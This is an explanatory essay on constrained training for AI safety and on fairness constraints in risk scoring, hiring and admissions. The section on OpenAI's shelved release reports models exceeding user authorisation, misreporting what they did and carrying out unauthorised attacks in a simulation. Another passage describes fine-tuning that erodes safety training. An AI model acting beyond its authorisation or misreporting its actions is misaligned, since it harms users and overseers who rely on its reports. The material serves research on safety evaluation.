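Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Agreement between workers was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. Workers also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned to score safe answers below zero and unsafe ones above it.

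Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d is a margin that the developer chooses, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training. Researchers applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot of that period. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added these to the training data. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that the crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and they also judged the answers more helpful.

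The attack prompts and new labels contributed to that fall, so it doesn't isolate the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues' comparison with fixed penalties is better evidence. They tried seven coefficients from 0.01 to 100. The extreme ones improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the multiplier did.

### A margin in training and a test afterwards

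Safe RLHF gives no guarantee that the finished model will meet the limit on new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues added a safety test to it and called the result HC-RLHF, for high-confidence RLHF. To make the candidate likely to pass, they train it under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

The constraint level τ is zero in their main experiments. The multiple K is

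K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

where B is the batch size in training, n is the number of prompts in the safety test, and t is about 1.28 for a failure probability δ of 10%. Chittepu and colleagues chose the numbers 4 and 2 because they worked well in practice. With 128 answers in a batch and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, training therefore aims for an average of −2.5 or lower.

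The standard deviation also changes how much training penalises individual answers. With K at 0.5, the penalty for an answer two standard deviations more harmful than average, measured relative to an average answer, is 1.5 times what it would be under the ordinary Lagrangian.

The safety test is a t-test on the cost model's scores for the finished model's answers to held-out prompts. In the same example, the average only has to be about −0.1 or lower to pass, so a candidate that met the stricter training constraint can do considerably worse on these prompts and still pass.

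Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models. They ran HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled training sets of 1,000, with δ at 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none broke the limit on a large held-out set. Thirty independent runs without a failure would put the true failure rate below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence, which is just under the 10% that the guarantee allows. But the resampled sets overlap, so the runs were not fully independent. The safety test also never faced a bad candidate, so the experiment shows little about how well it rejects them.

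A second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and stricter limits, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods produced models that met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF produced models that met limits of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run.

The researchers also asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the answers that the two methods' models gave to 100 new prompts:

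| Model | Quality judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The leads in helpfulness are too large to be due to chance. The evidence on harmlessness is weaker, because two equally harmless models would show leads this large about 6% and 10% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues report a similar pattern for Qwen2-1.5B.

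Surprisingly, HC-RLHF was more helpful even though its constraint was stricter. When both answers were safe, the reward model also scored HC-RLHF's answer higher 70% of the time for Llama and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B. Tightening a constraint cannot raise the highest reward a model could reach, so some other effect of the training must explain the gain.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee in HC-RLHF applies to the cost model's average score, which has no natural zero. Chittepu and colleagues left out the safe and unsafe labels and trained their cost model only on comparisons between answers. Adding three points to every score would not change any predicted preference, because preferences depend only on the differences between scores. But it would raise an average of −2, which meets a limit of zero, to +1, which breaks it. So "average cost at most zero" does not correspond to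 any stated amount of harm, and neither does −9 or −12.

Restoring the labels would help, but the cost model would still make mistakes. The cost models of Dai and colleagues correctly classified between 85% and 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Training can favour harmful answers that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless, as happened with the molecules designed to satisfy a toxicity predictor. The safety test cannot detect this because it uses the same cost model.

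A developer could instead have people label a sample of the finished model's answers. If 59 randomly chosen answers were all labelled harmless, that would support a 5% limit on the share of harmful answers, with δ at 5%. Human labelling is slow and people disagree about harm, but an outsider would understand what the limit measures.

Limiting an average also lets good answers offset terrible ones. If a model's cost is −5 for 90% of its answers and +20 for the rest, its average is −2.5, which is below zero. HC-RLHF's training constraint would discourage this model because its costs have a standard deviation of 7.5, but the model would still pass the safety test.

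Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that the problem remains even when the measure of harm cannot go below zero. For example, a model allowed to get worse by at most 0.1 on average can get worse by 1.1 on 9% of prompts and stay the same on the others. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes that, at every cost level, the new model must have no larger a share of answers above that level than a reference model has. This prevents the new model from making up for rare grave answers with many mild ones, but it only guarantees that the model is as safe as the reference model.

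Using a t-test is less of a concern with 4,000 prompts, unless extreme scores are very rare. If the scores had a standard deviation of 5 and had to lie between −20 and 20, the margin would be 0.1 with the t-test and about 0.68 with Hoeffding's inequality. A developer could probably accept the larger margin here in order to use the stricter method.

Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts in use come from the same population as those in the test. This assumption is harder to defend because, as they warn, harmful prompts may become more common or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

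The test also applies only to the finished model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some methods run many altered versions of a model during training to collect people's judgements. It proposes an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps all these versions within the harm limits. This protection matters most when ordinary users give the feedback.

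### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power, and many developers tune models without it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) combines DPO with a Lagrange multiplier. This method trains two models, one for helpfulness alone and one for both helpfulness and safety, whereas Safe RLHF trains three. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), other methods either try several fixed multipliers or relabel the pairs so that an answer that breaks the safety rules always counts as the worse one.

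Constraints also help with unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data. A model can easily forget too much, so *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) trains it to forget the chosen data while limiting its loss on the data it should retain. The method first trains the model fully with a starting multiplier, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the multiplier, one step at a time.

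Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, deal with the problem of averages by setting a limit for each training prompt, with its own multiplier. They started from a Llama model with seven billion parameters that they had tuned only to be helpful. For every unsafe prompt, the probability of a refusal had to be above a set level, and for every safe prompt it had to be below another. The objective was to stay close to the original helpful model. The researchers compared this with a limit on the average and with a fixed penalty:

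| Method | Constraint loss on the worst 5% of test prompts | Distance from the helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Average limit | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit for each prompt | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The model with a limit for each prompt refused all the held-out unsafe prompts, and its score on a standard test of helpfulness fell by 5%, compared with 9% for other methods at the same refusal rate. On a different set of prompts, a cost model from the Safe RLHF project classified 96% of answers as harmless with a limit for each prompt, 78% under the stricter of two average limits, and 71% with a fixed penalty. The 78% figure varied widely between runs.

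Tightening an average limit is not an easy substitute for setting a limit on every prompt. When Hounie and colleagues did this on a different task, ranking search results, the largest violations hardly changed, and raising the fixed penalty had the same result. Because limits on every prompt can be too strict, they also tested a version that relaxes the limit where it is hard to meet. The resulting model stayed closer to the helpful model, but only 60% to 77% of its answers were harmless, depending on how strongly the training discouraged relaxing the limits.

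Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of prompts on which a model gets worse. They worry that a company could weaken a safe model's safety training by fine-tuning it on new data. For each prompt in a safety dataset, they measure how much the loss on a good answer rises above its starting value. They allow a rise of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts.

A count like this has no useful slope, so the paper uses a surrogate. With its settings, a rise in the loss counts as ten times its size, so a rise of 0.1 counts as one violation and a rise of 0.3 as three. Every real violation counts at least once, so keeping the surrogate rate at or below 5% keeps the real rate at or below 5% too. The surrogate rate is also an average, so this limit means the rises must average at most 0.005, with any fall in the loss counted as zero. Improvement on easy prompts therefore cannot make up for damage on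 others.

This method enforces the limit without accumulating a multiplier. If an ordinary training step would move the model towards the limit too fast, the program changes the step just enough to prevent this. Each training step takes about twice as long.

To test the method, they fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The other half came from one of three ordinary tasks, the hardest being school mathematics problems. A classifier then judged the answers to 700 harmful prompts:

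| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful, constrained | Correct maths answers before | Correct, ordinary fine-tuning | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

Entesari and Fazlyab designed the constraint to keep harm near its starting level, and it did so in all three models. However, the smallest model lost most of its improvement in mathematics as a result.

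The models were already giving many harmful answers when the experiment began, though. Each had gone through extra training on 5,000 safe answers, which raised the rate of harmful answers from 43% to 55% for the larger Qwen model and from 55% to 79% for Llama. The constraint only limited further increases, so the constrained Llama model still gave harmful answers to about four in five of these prompts.

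### When a company decides not to release a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

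Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI seems to have treated staying within the user's authorisation as a requirement, because the gain in persistence did not make up for the failure. The result was much like No Solution Found (NSF). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that users kept the existing models while OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

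None of these three reports mentions a numerical limit, a failure probability or a confidence bound. OpenAI may have used such figures internally, but without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell how likely a model slightly below the required standard would be to pass the tests.

OpenAI's announcement of its previous model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports how often models exceeded their permitted scope in a test with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. The 0% result is stronger evidence if the test included many cases.

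The choice of test matters at least as much. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. A model can therefore do better than its predecessor in one test of staying within scope and worse in another. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6 Astra's successor, users kept Astra and other models, so at least one of the models they fell back on had problems too.

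About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports its prices and benchmark scores, but gives neither its results on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed nor a statistical bound. If OpenAI used the same tests to find GPT-6.1's faults and to approve GPT-6.2, passing them is weaker evidence than passing fresh tests would be.

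InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model's cybersecurity risk as critical and responded to the new models' risks with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. A filter can block a single request even if the model's average behaviour is within its limit, but only if it classifies the request as dangerous.

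## Can a constraint make outcomes worse, and who should choose it?

A constraint rules out some solutions, so the best solution that meets it can never score better on the objective than the best solution without it. In the résumé example, limiting the gap between groups to 0.1 raised the squared error by 36%. When the objective is to prevent violent crime or to help students graduate, a worse result harms people, and critics of fairness constraints have tried to measure that harm.

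### What equal detention rates cost

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies the decision to detain or release defendants before trial. In its model, detaining someone who would otherwise have committed a violent crime adds 1 to the court's objective, and every detention subtracts c, the harm of a detention as a fraction of the harm of a violent crime (between 0 and 1). If a defendant's risk of committing a violent crime is p, detaining that person adds p − c on average. The court therefore does best by detaining everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever group they belong to.

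Demographic parity adds the constraint that the court must detain the same share of two groups. The court should still detain the riskiest people within each group, but the cut-off usually has to differ between groups because their risks are rarely spread in the same way. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove this and a matching result for equal false positive rates.

Suppose groups A and B have 100 defendants each and the court has room to detain 60 people. Every defendant has either a 40% or a 20% chance of committing a violent crime. There are 40 high-risk people in group A and 20 in group B.

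| Rule | Detained from A | Detained from B | Crimes prevented | Crimes by released defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 40 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Shares within ten percentage points | 35 | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 22 | 30 |

The court equalises the shares by releasing ten people from group A with a 40% risk and detaining ten from group B with a 20% risk, which leads to two more crimes, a rise of 7%. But among people who would not have committed a crime, the first rule detains a third of group A and only about a sixth of group B.

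Real data give similar results. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to compare rules that each detained 30% of them. Detaining equal shares of Black and white defendants led to an estimated 9% more violent crime than a rule with no fairness constraint, and 17% of the people detained were low-risk. The estimated increase was 7% with equal false positive rates, and 4% with equal detention rates for Black and white defendants who had similar numbers of previous convictions. The unconstrained rule would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

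These harms come from requiring exact equality, and a looser limit reduces them, as the middle row of the table shows. They also depend on a narrow objective, which leaves out long-term effects and treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful. Detaining the only carer of young children arguably does more harm than detaining someone without children. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court can reduce the disparities while keeping a single cut-off for everyone, by estimating risk more accurately, raising the cut-off, or requiring supervision in the community instead of jail.

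### Worse on every goal

In the detention example, the constraint leads to extra crimes but at least gives the court equal shares. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that some constraints worsen every outcome the decision-maker cares about, including the position of the group the constraints were meant to help.

In their example, a college has a limited number of places. The people with a say in admissions all want more graduates, and none of them opposes admitting more students from a disadvantaged group, but they disagree about how much weight to give the second goal. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another policy that all of them prefer.

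These constraints define fairness in terms of cause and effect. Counterfactual equalised odds requires the college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission if their race had been different, even if that difference would have changed their schooling and therefore their test scores.

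In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each definition of fairness produced fewer graduates and fewer students from the disadvantaged group than some other policy. Under counterfactual fairness, the college had to admit students by lottery, with the same chance for everyone. The applicants with the highest chance of admission might have had any test score if their race had been different, so their chance in that case is an average over all applicants of the other race. Counterfactual fairness requires this average to equal their actual chance. Since no one has a higher chance, every applicant of the other race must have the same one. Repeating the comparison from the other group shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

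A college can easily admit more disadvantaged students than a lottery would and also produce more graduates. Suppose 100 applicants from the majority and 100 from a disadvantaged group compete for 50 places. Of these, 50 majority applicants and 30 disadvantaged ones have an 80% chance of graduating, and the rest have a 40% chance. On average, a lottery admits 25 people from each group, and 28 of the 50 graduate. If the college instead admits the 30 stronger disadvantaged applicants and 20 of the stronger majority ones, it admits five more disadvantaged students than the lottery, and an average of 40 students graduate.

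Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, several causal definitions lead to this kind of domination for almost every population. First, the decision-makers must agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, so they differ only in how they weigh one group against the other. Second, the value of admitting an applicant must vary continuously, with no large block of applicants exactly tied. The only populations excluded by "almost every" are those that depend on an exact numerical coincidence. The researchers prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, one of the definitions in the student-grade experiments.

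However, an undominated policy can sometimes satisfy counterfactual predictive parity, though not in the admissions example. This constraint requires only that rejected applicants from each group would have been equally likely to graduate if admitted. The college could also avoid the lottery if a change of race would move every test score by the same number of points. It could then satisfy counterfactual fairness with two cut-offs that many points apart.

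The theorem is also about policies that meet the definitions exactly. A loose enough limit would allow some undominated policies, because even the best policy has a finite disparity.

"Every stakeholder" here means only people who judge a policy by its overall results. A majority applicant with a 40% chance of graduating has a one in four chance of a place under the lottery and none under the alternative, so the alternative leaves this person worse off. The theorem also leaves out the preference of someone who believes that race should not affect admission, even indirectly and whatever the results.

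### Rights, duties and prices

That last person can reply to both papers that some limits are not preferences. If an applicant has a right not to lose a job because of her sex, the employer can't override it by showing that discrimination would raise profits. Lowering the objective doesn't count against such a limit, since a limit that never did so would be unnecessary. Thomas and colleagues intend their framework for cases like this, in which at least one constraint is strictly more important than the other aims.

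But the appeal to rights doesn't settle which limit to adopt. Applying one cut-off to all defendants fits the familiar idea that equality means holding everyone to the same legal standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that with separate cut-offs, a court could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. US courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, their most demanding test of whether the government may treat people differently by race. Here, a legal right supports the policy without the fairness constraint.

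A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total effect on people's welfare, would say that every limit involves a loss, whether or not anyone looks at it. Two more crimes mean two more victims. If unequal detention also does harm, for instance by destroying trust in the courts, that harm belongs in the objective too. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend much the same approach for admissions, writing the preference for diversity into the objective. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out people's preferences. Someone also has to choose the weight on diversity, which is a fixed penalty coefficient with no obvious scale.

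A utilitarian may still want a strict limit in practice. Estimates of benefit are often wrong, and a company that may exceed a limit whenever the benefits look large enough has a reason to overestimate them. A fixed limit is also easier to check. On this view, though, people should revise the limit if it turns out to sacrifice too much benefit. The Lagrange multiplier measures how much benefit is lost as the limit tightens. In the detention example, that is one additional crime for every ten percentage points by which the limit narrows the gap. Someone who regards equal detention as a right would not change the limit because of that figure.

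Giving every limit strict priority is hard to defend. The limit on low blood sugar, for example, rules out any policy that makes low blood sugar even slightly more common, however much the policy reduces dangerously high blood sugar. Many doctors would at least want to discuss such a policy with the patient.

### When two reasonable limits conflict

COMPAS is commercial software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings can be true. If high-risk ratings are equally reliable for two groups and the program misses the same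 share of reoffenders in each, then the group with the higher reoffending rate will also have a larger share of its non-reoffenders rated high-risk.

The argument needs four quantities for each group:

- the base rate p, the share of people who reoffend
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low-risk
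- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly rates pN(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. The group has (1 − p)N non-reoffenders, so dividing by that number gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

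If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 150 | 90 |
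| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A better training method can't remove this difference while the PPV and FNR stay as they are. If a user requires a false positive rate of 30% in both groups and keeps the FNR at 0.3, the program must rate 210 non-reoffenders in the second group high-risk, and only half of that group's high-risk ratings are correct. If the user instead requires 13% in both groups and keeps the PPV at 0.7, the program misses 70% of the reoffenders in the first group.

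In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal across the two groups, then by the formula the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two, because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

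Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, found the same conflict in programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions: the probabilities are accurate within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. It can approximately meet them only if it comes close to one of these two cases. The result also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

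Neither theorem rules out loose limits. A user who allows the false positive rates to differ by 20 percentage points can accept the two groups in the table, and the limits in the student-grade experiments were about that loose. If the limits are too tight to satisfy together, a Seldonian algorithm should usually return No Solution Found (NSF), but it would do the same with too little data. More data helps only in the second case, so it is worth using the formula to check the limits against the base rates before training.

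Which condition to relax depends on how people will use the scores. Chouldechova notes that some programs use risk scores to direct people to support instead of punishment. The false negative rate then matters more, because someone wrongly rated low-risk goes without help they need, while someone wrongly rated high-risk may get help they don't need.

### Limits on the wrong thing

Even a single, feasible constraint can fail if it limits the wrong quantity. Courts want to predict crime, but their records show arrests. Suppose two groups commit crimes at the same rate, but the police arrest 80% of the offenders in group A and 50% of those in group B. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would have a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so it would meet any limit on the difference between their rates. But a court that followed it would detain 80% of the offenders in group A and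 50% of those in group B. A safety test would not detect the problem, because it would use the same arrest records.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues are less concerned about this for violent crime than for minor offences. They cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matched the reports of victims and of offenders themselves.

A constraint can also permit the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Calibration requires people with the same risk score to reoffend at the same rate in every group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants. In both groups 20% reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score of at least 30%. He uses detailed records to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and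 the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet he detains only Black defendants. Carelessness with data could have a similar effect, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions.

A system can also satisfy a limit on differences between groups by treating one group worse without helping the other. In the earlier detention example, a court with room for 80 people could achieve equal shares by detaining 40 from each group. This would add 20 low-risk people from group B, and nobody in group A would benefit. A user who wanted fewer unnecessary detentions in group A would have to limit those directly.

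Someone had at least thought about all of these harms. Constraints do nothing about harms that no one has thought of, so the case for constraints depends partly on whether naming harms is easier than writing a good objective.

Constraints are probably often easier for users to set than objectives. A user who sets a constraint only has to recognise the harm, such as low blood sugar, but one who writes an objective to prevent it has to specify how bad it is relative to everything else the system does. People can also add a constraint after an accident without revising the trade-offs among the old ones, whereas a new penalty can upset a balance that took many training runs to find.

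Nobody can be sure that a list of harms is complete, but a broad objective can cover harms missing from the list. For example, if a hospital maximises patients' health two years after treatment, a side effect that no doctor foresaw still lowers the score. A list of known side effects would miss it. A constraint can also replace one harm with another. A tumour classifier that may miss only 0.1% of malignant tumours could meet the limit by flagging nearly everyone for a biopsy, unless the objective or another constraint counts the false alarms.

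The case for naming harms is therefore strongest for a system with a narrow task and a long record of known failures, such as an insulin calculator. A general-purpose language model can cause harm in far more ways, so its developers have less reason to trust any list of harms. But nobody has a complete objective for the model either, so developers still benefit from limiting the harms they know about.

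### The user, the developer or the law

Thomas and colleagues have the user decide what counts as undesirable and set the failure probability, while the algorithm's designer makes sure that it respects those limits. They divide the work this way because users are often experts in medicine or education but not in statistics.

Letting the user choose the limit works well when the user bears the harm or has a duty to the person who does. In hiring, the user is the employer, but a badly chosen limit harms the applicants, who have no say in it. An employer who accepts a gap of 0.5 instead of 0.1 gets more accurate predictions, and one who accepts a failure probability of 20% is more likely to get a solution at all, but both choices increase the risk to applicants.

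A developer who sells the same program to many employers can see mistakes that no single customer would notice, and can pool enough data for a safety test when one employer's 1,000 past applicants are too few. But the pooled applicants may differ from those of any particular employer, so passing the test would not guarantee that the program meets the limit for each employer. The developer also has a reason to avoid strict limits, since they may make the program less attractive to customers. With a large language model, the customer may have little choice, because only the developer can retrain it.

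The law can protect the interests of people who are neither users nor developers. It can set a numerical threshold or state a general duty, and US employment law has examples of both.

The number comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires half of the men who apply and 38% of the women, the ratio is 0.76, which is too low. A programmer could write this as a constraint function:

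g(θ) = 0.8 − (lower selection rate / higher selection rate)

Unlike a Seldonian constraint, the rule applies to the observed ratio, which may be low by chance. If 20 men and 20 women apply and each has a 50% chance of success, the ratio falls below 0.8 about 46% of the time. The guidelines make some allowance for small numbers. A low ratio can also be legal, because the employer can defend the selection procedure as job-related and necessary for the business. The law is therefore less absolute than a strict constraint, but the employer must do more than say the procedure is profitable.

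Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can make employers liable for practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, even if they didn't intend to discriminate, but it doesn't specify a ratio.

According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent its final rule for White House review on 16 October 2026. The rule would withdraw the interpretive parts of the EEOC's version of the guidelines, which is the version that matters most to private employers. The text was not yet public, but these parts likely include the guidance on identifying adverse impact, which contains the four-fifths threshold. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Employers' existing obligations generally remain until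 the rule takes effect. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII to the extent that they allow liability for unequal effects alone.

National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that withdrawing the guidelines does not change Title VII, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its rules on unequal effects. But employers would lose the protection they get from validating their tests as the guidelines describe.

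A general duty can adapt to cases that a fixed ratio handles badly, such as a job with very few applicants, but a program can't use it as a training constraint until someone turns it into a number. An employer who wants to constrain a hiring model under Title VII alone has to choose a threshold, and may learn only in court whether it was strict enough. Withdrawing the official ratio would therefore leave the user or the developer to choose one, while they remained liable for the result.

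The EEOC has separately proposed ending the guidelines' record-keeping requirements, which include keeping data that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. This proposal is at an earlier stage, and some state and local requirements would remain. The proposal could matter more than the loss of the ratio, because an employer with no record of which applicants were women can't calculate the difference between men's and women's selection rates or run a safety test on it, whoever sets the limit.
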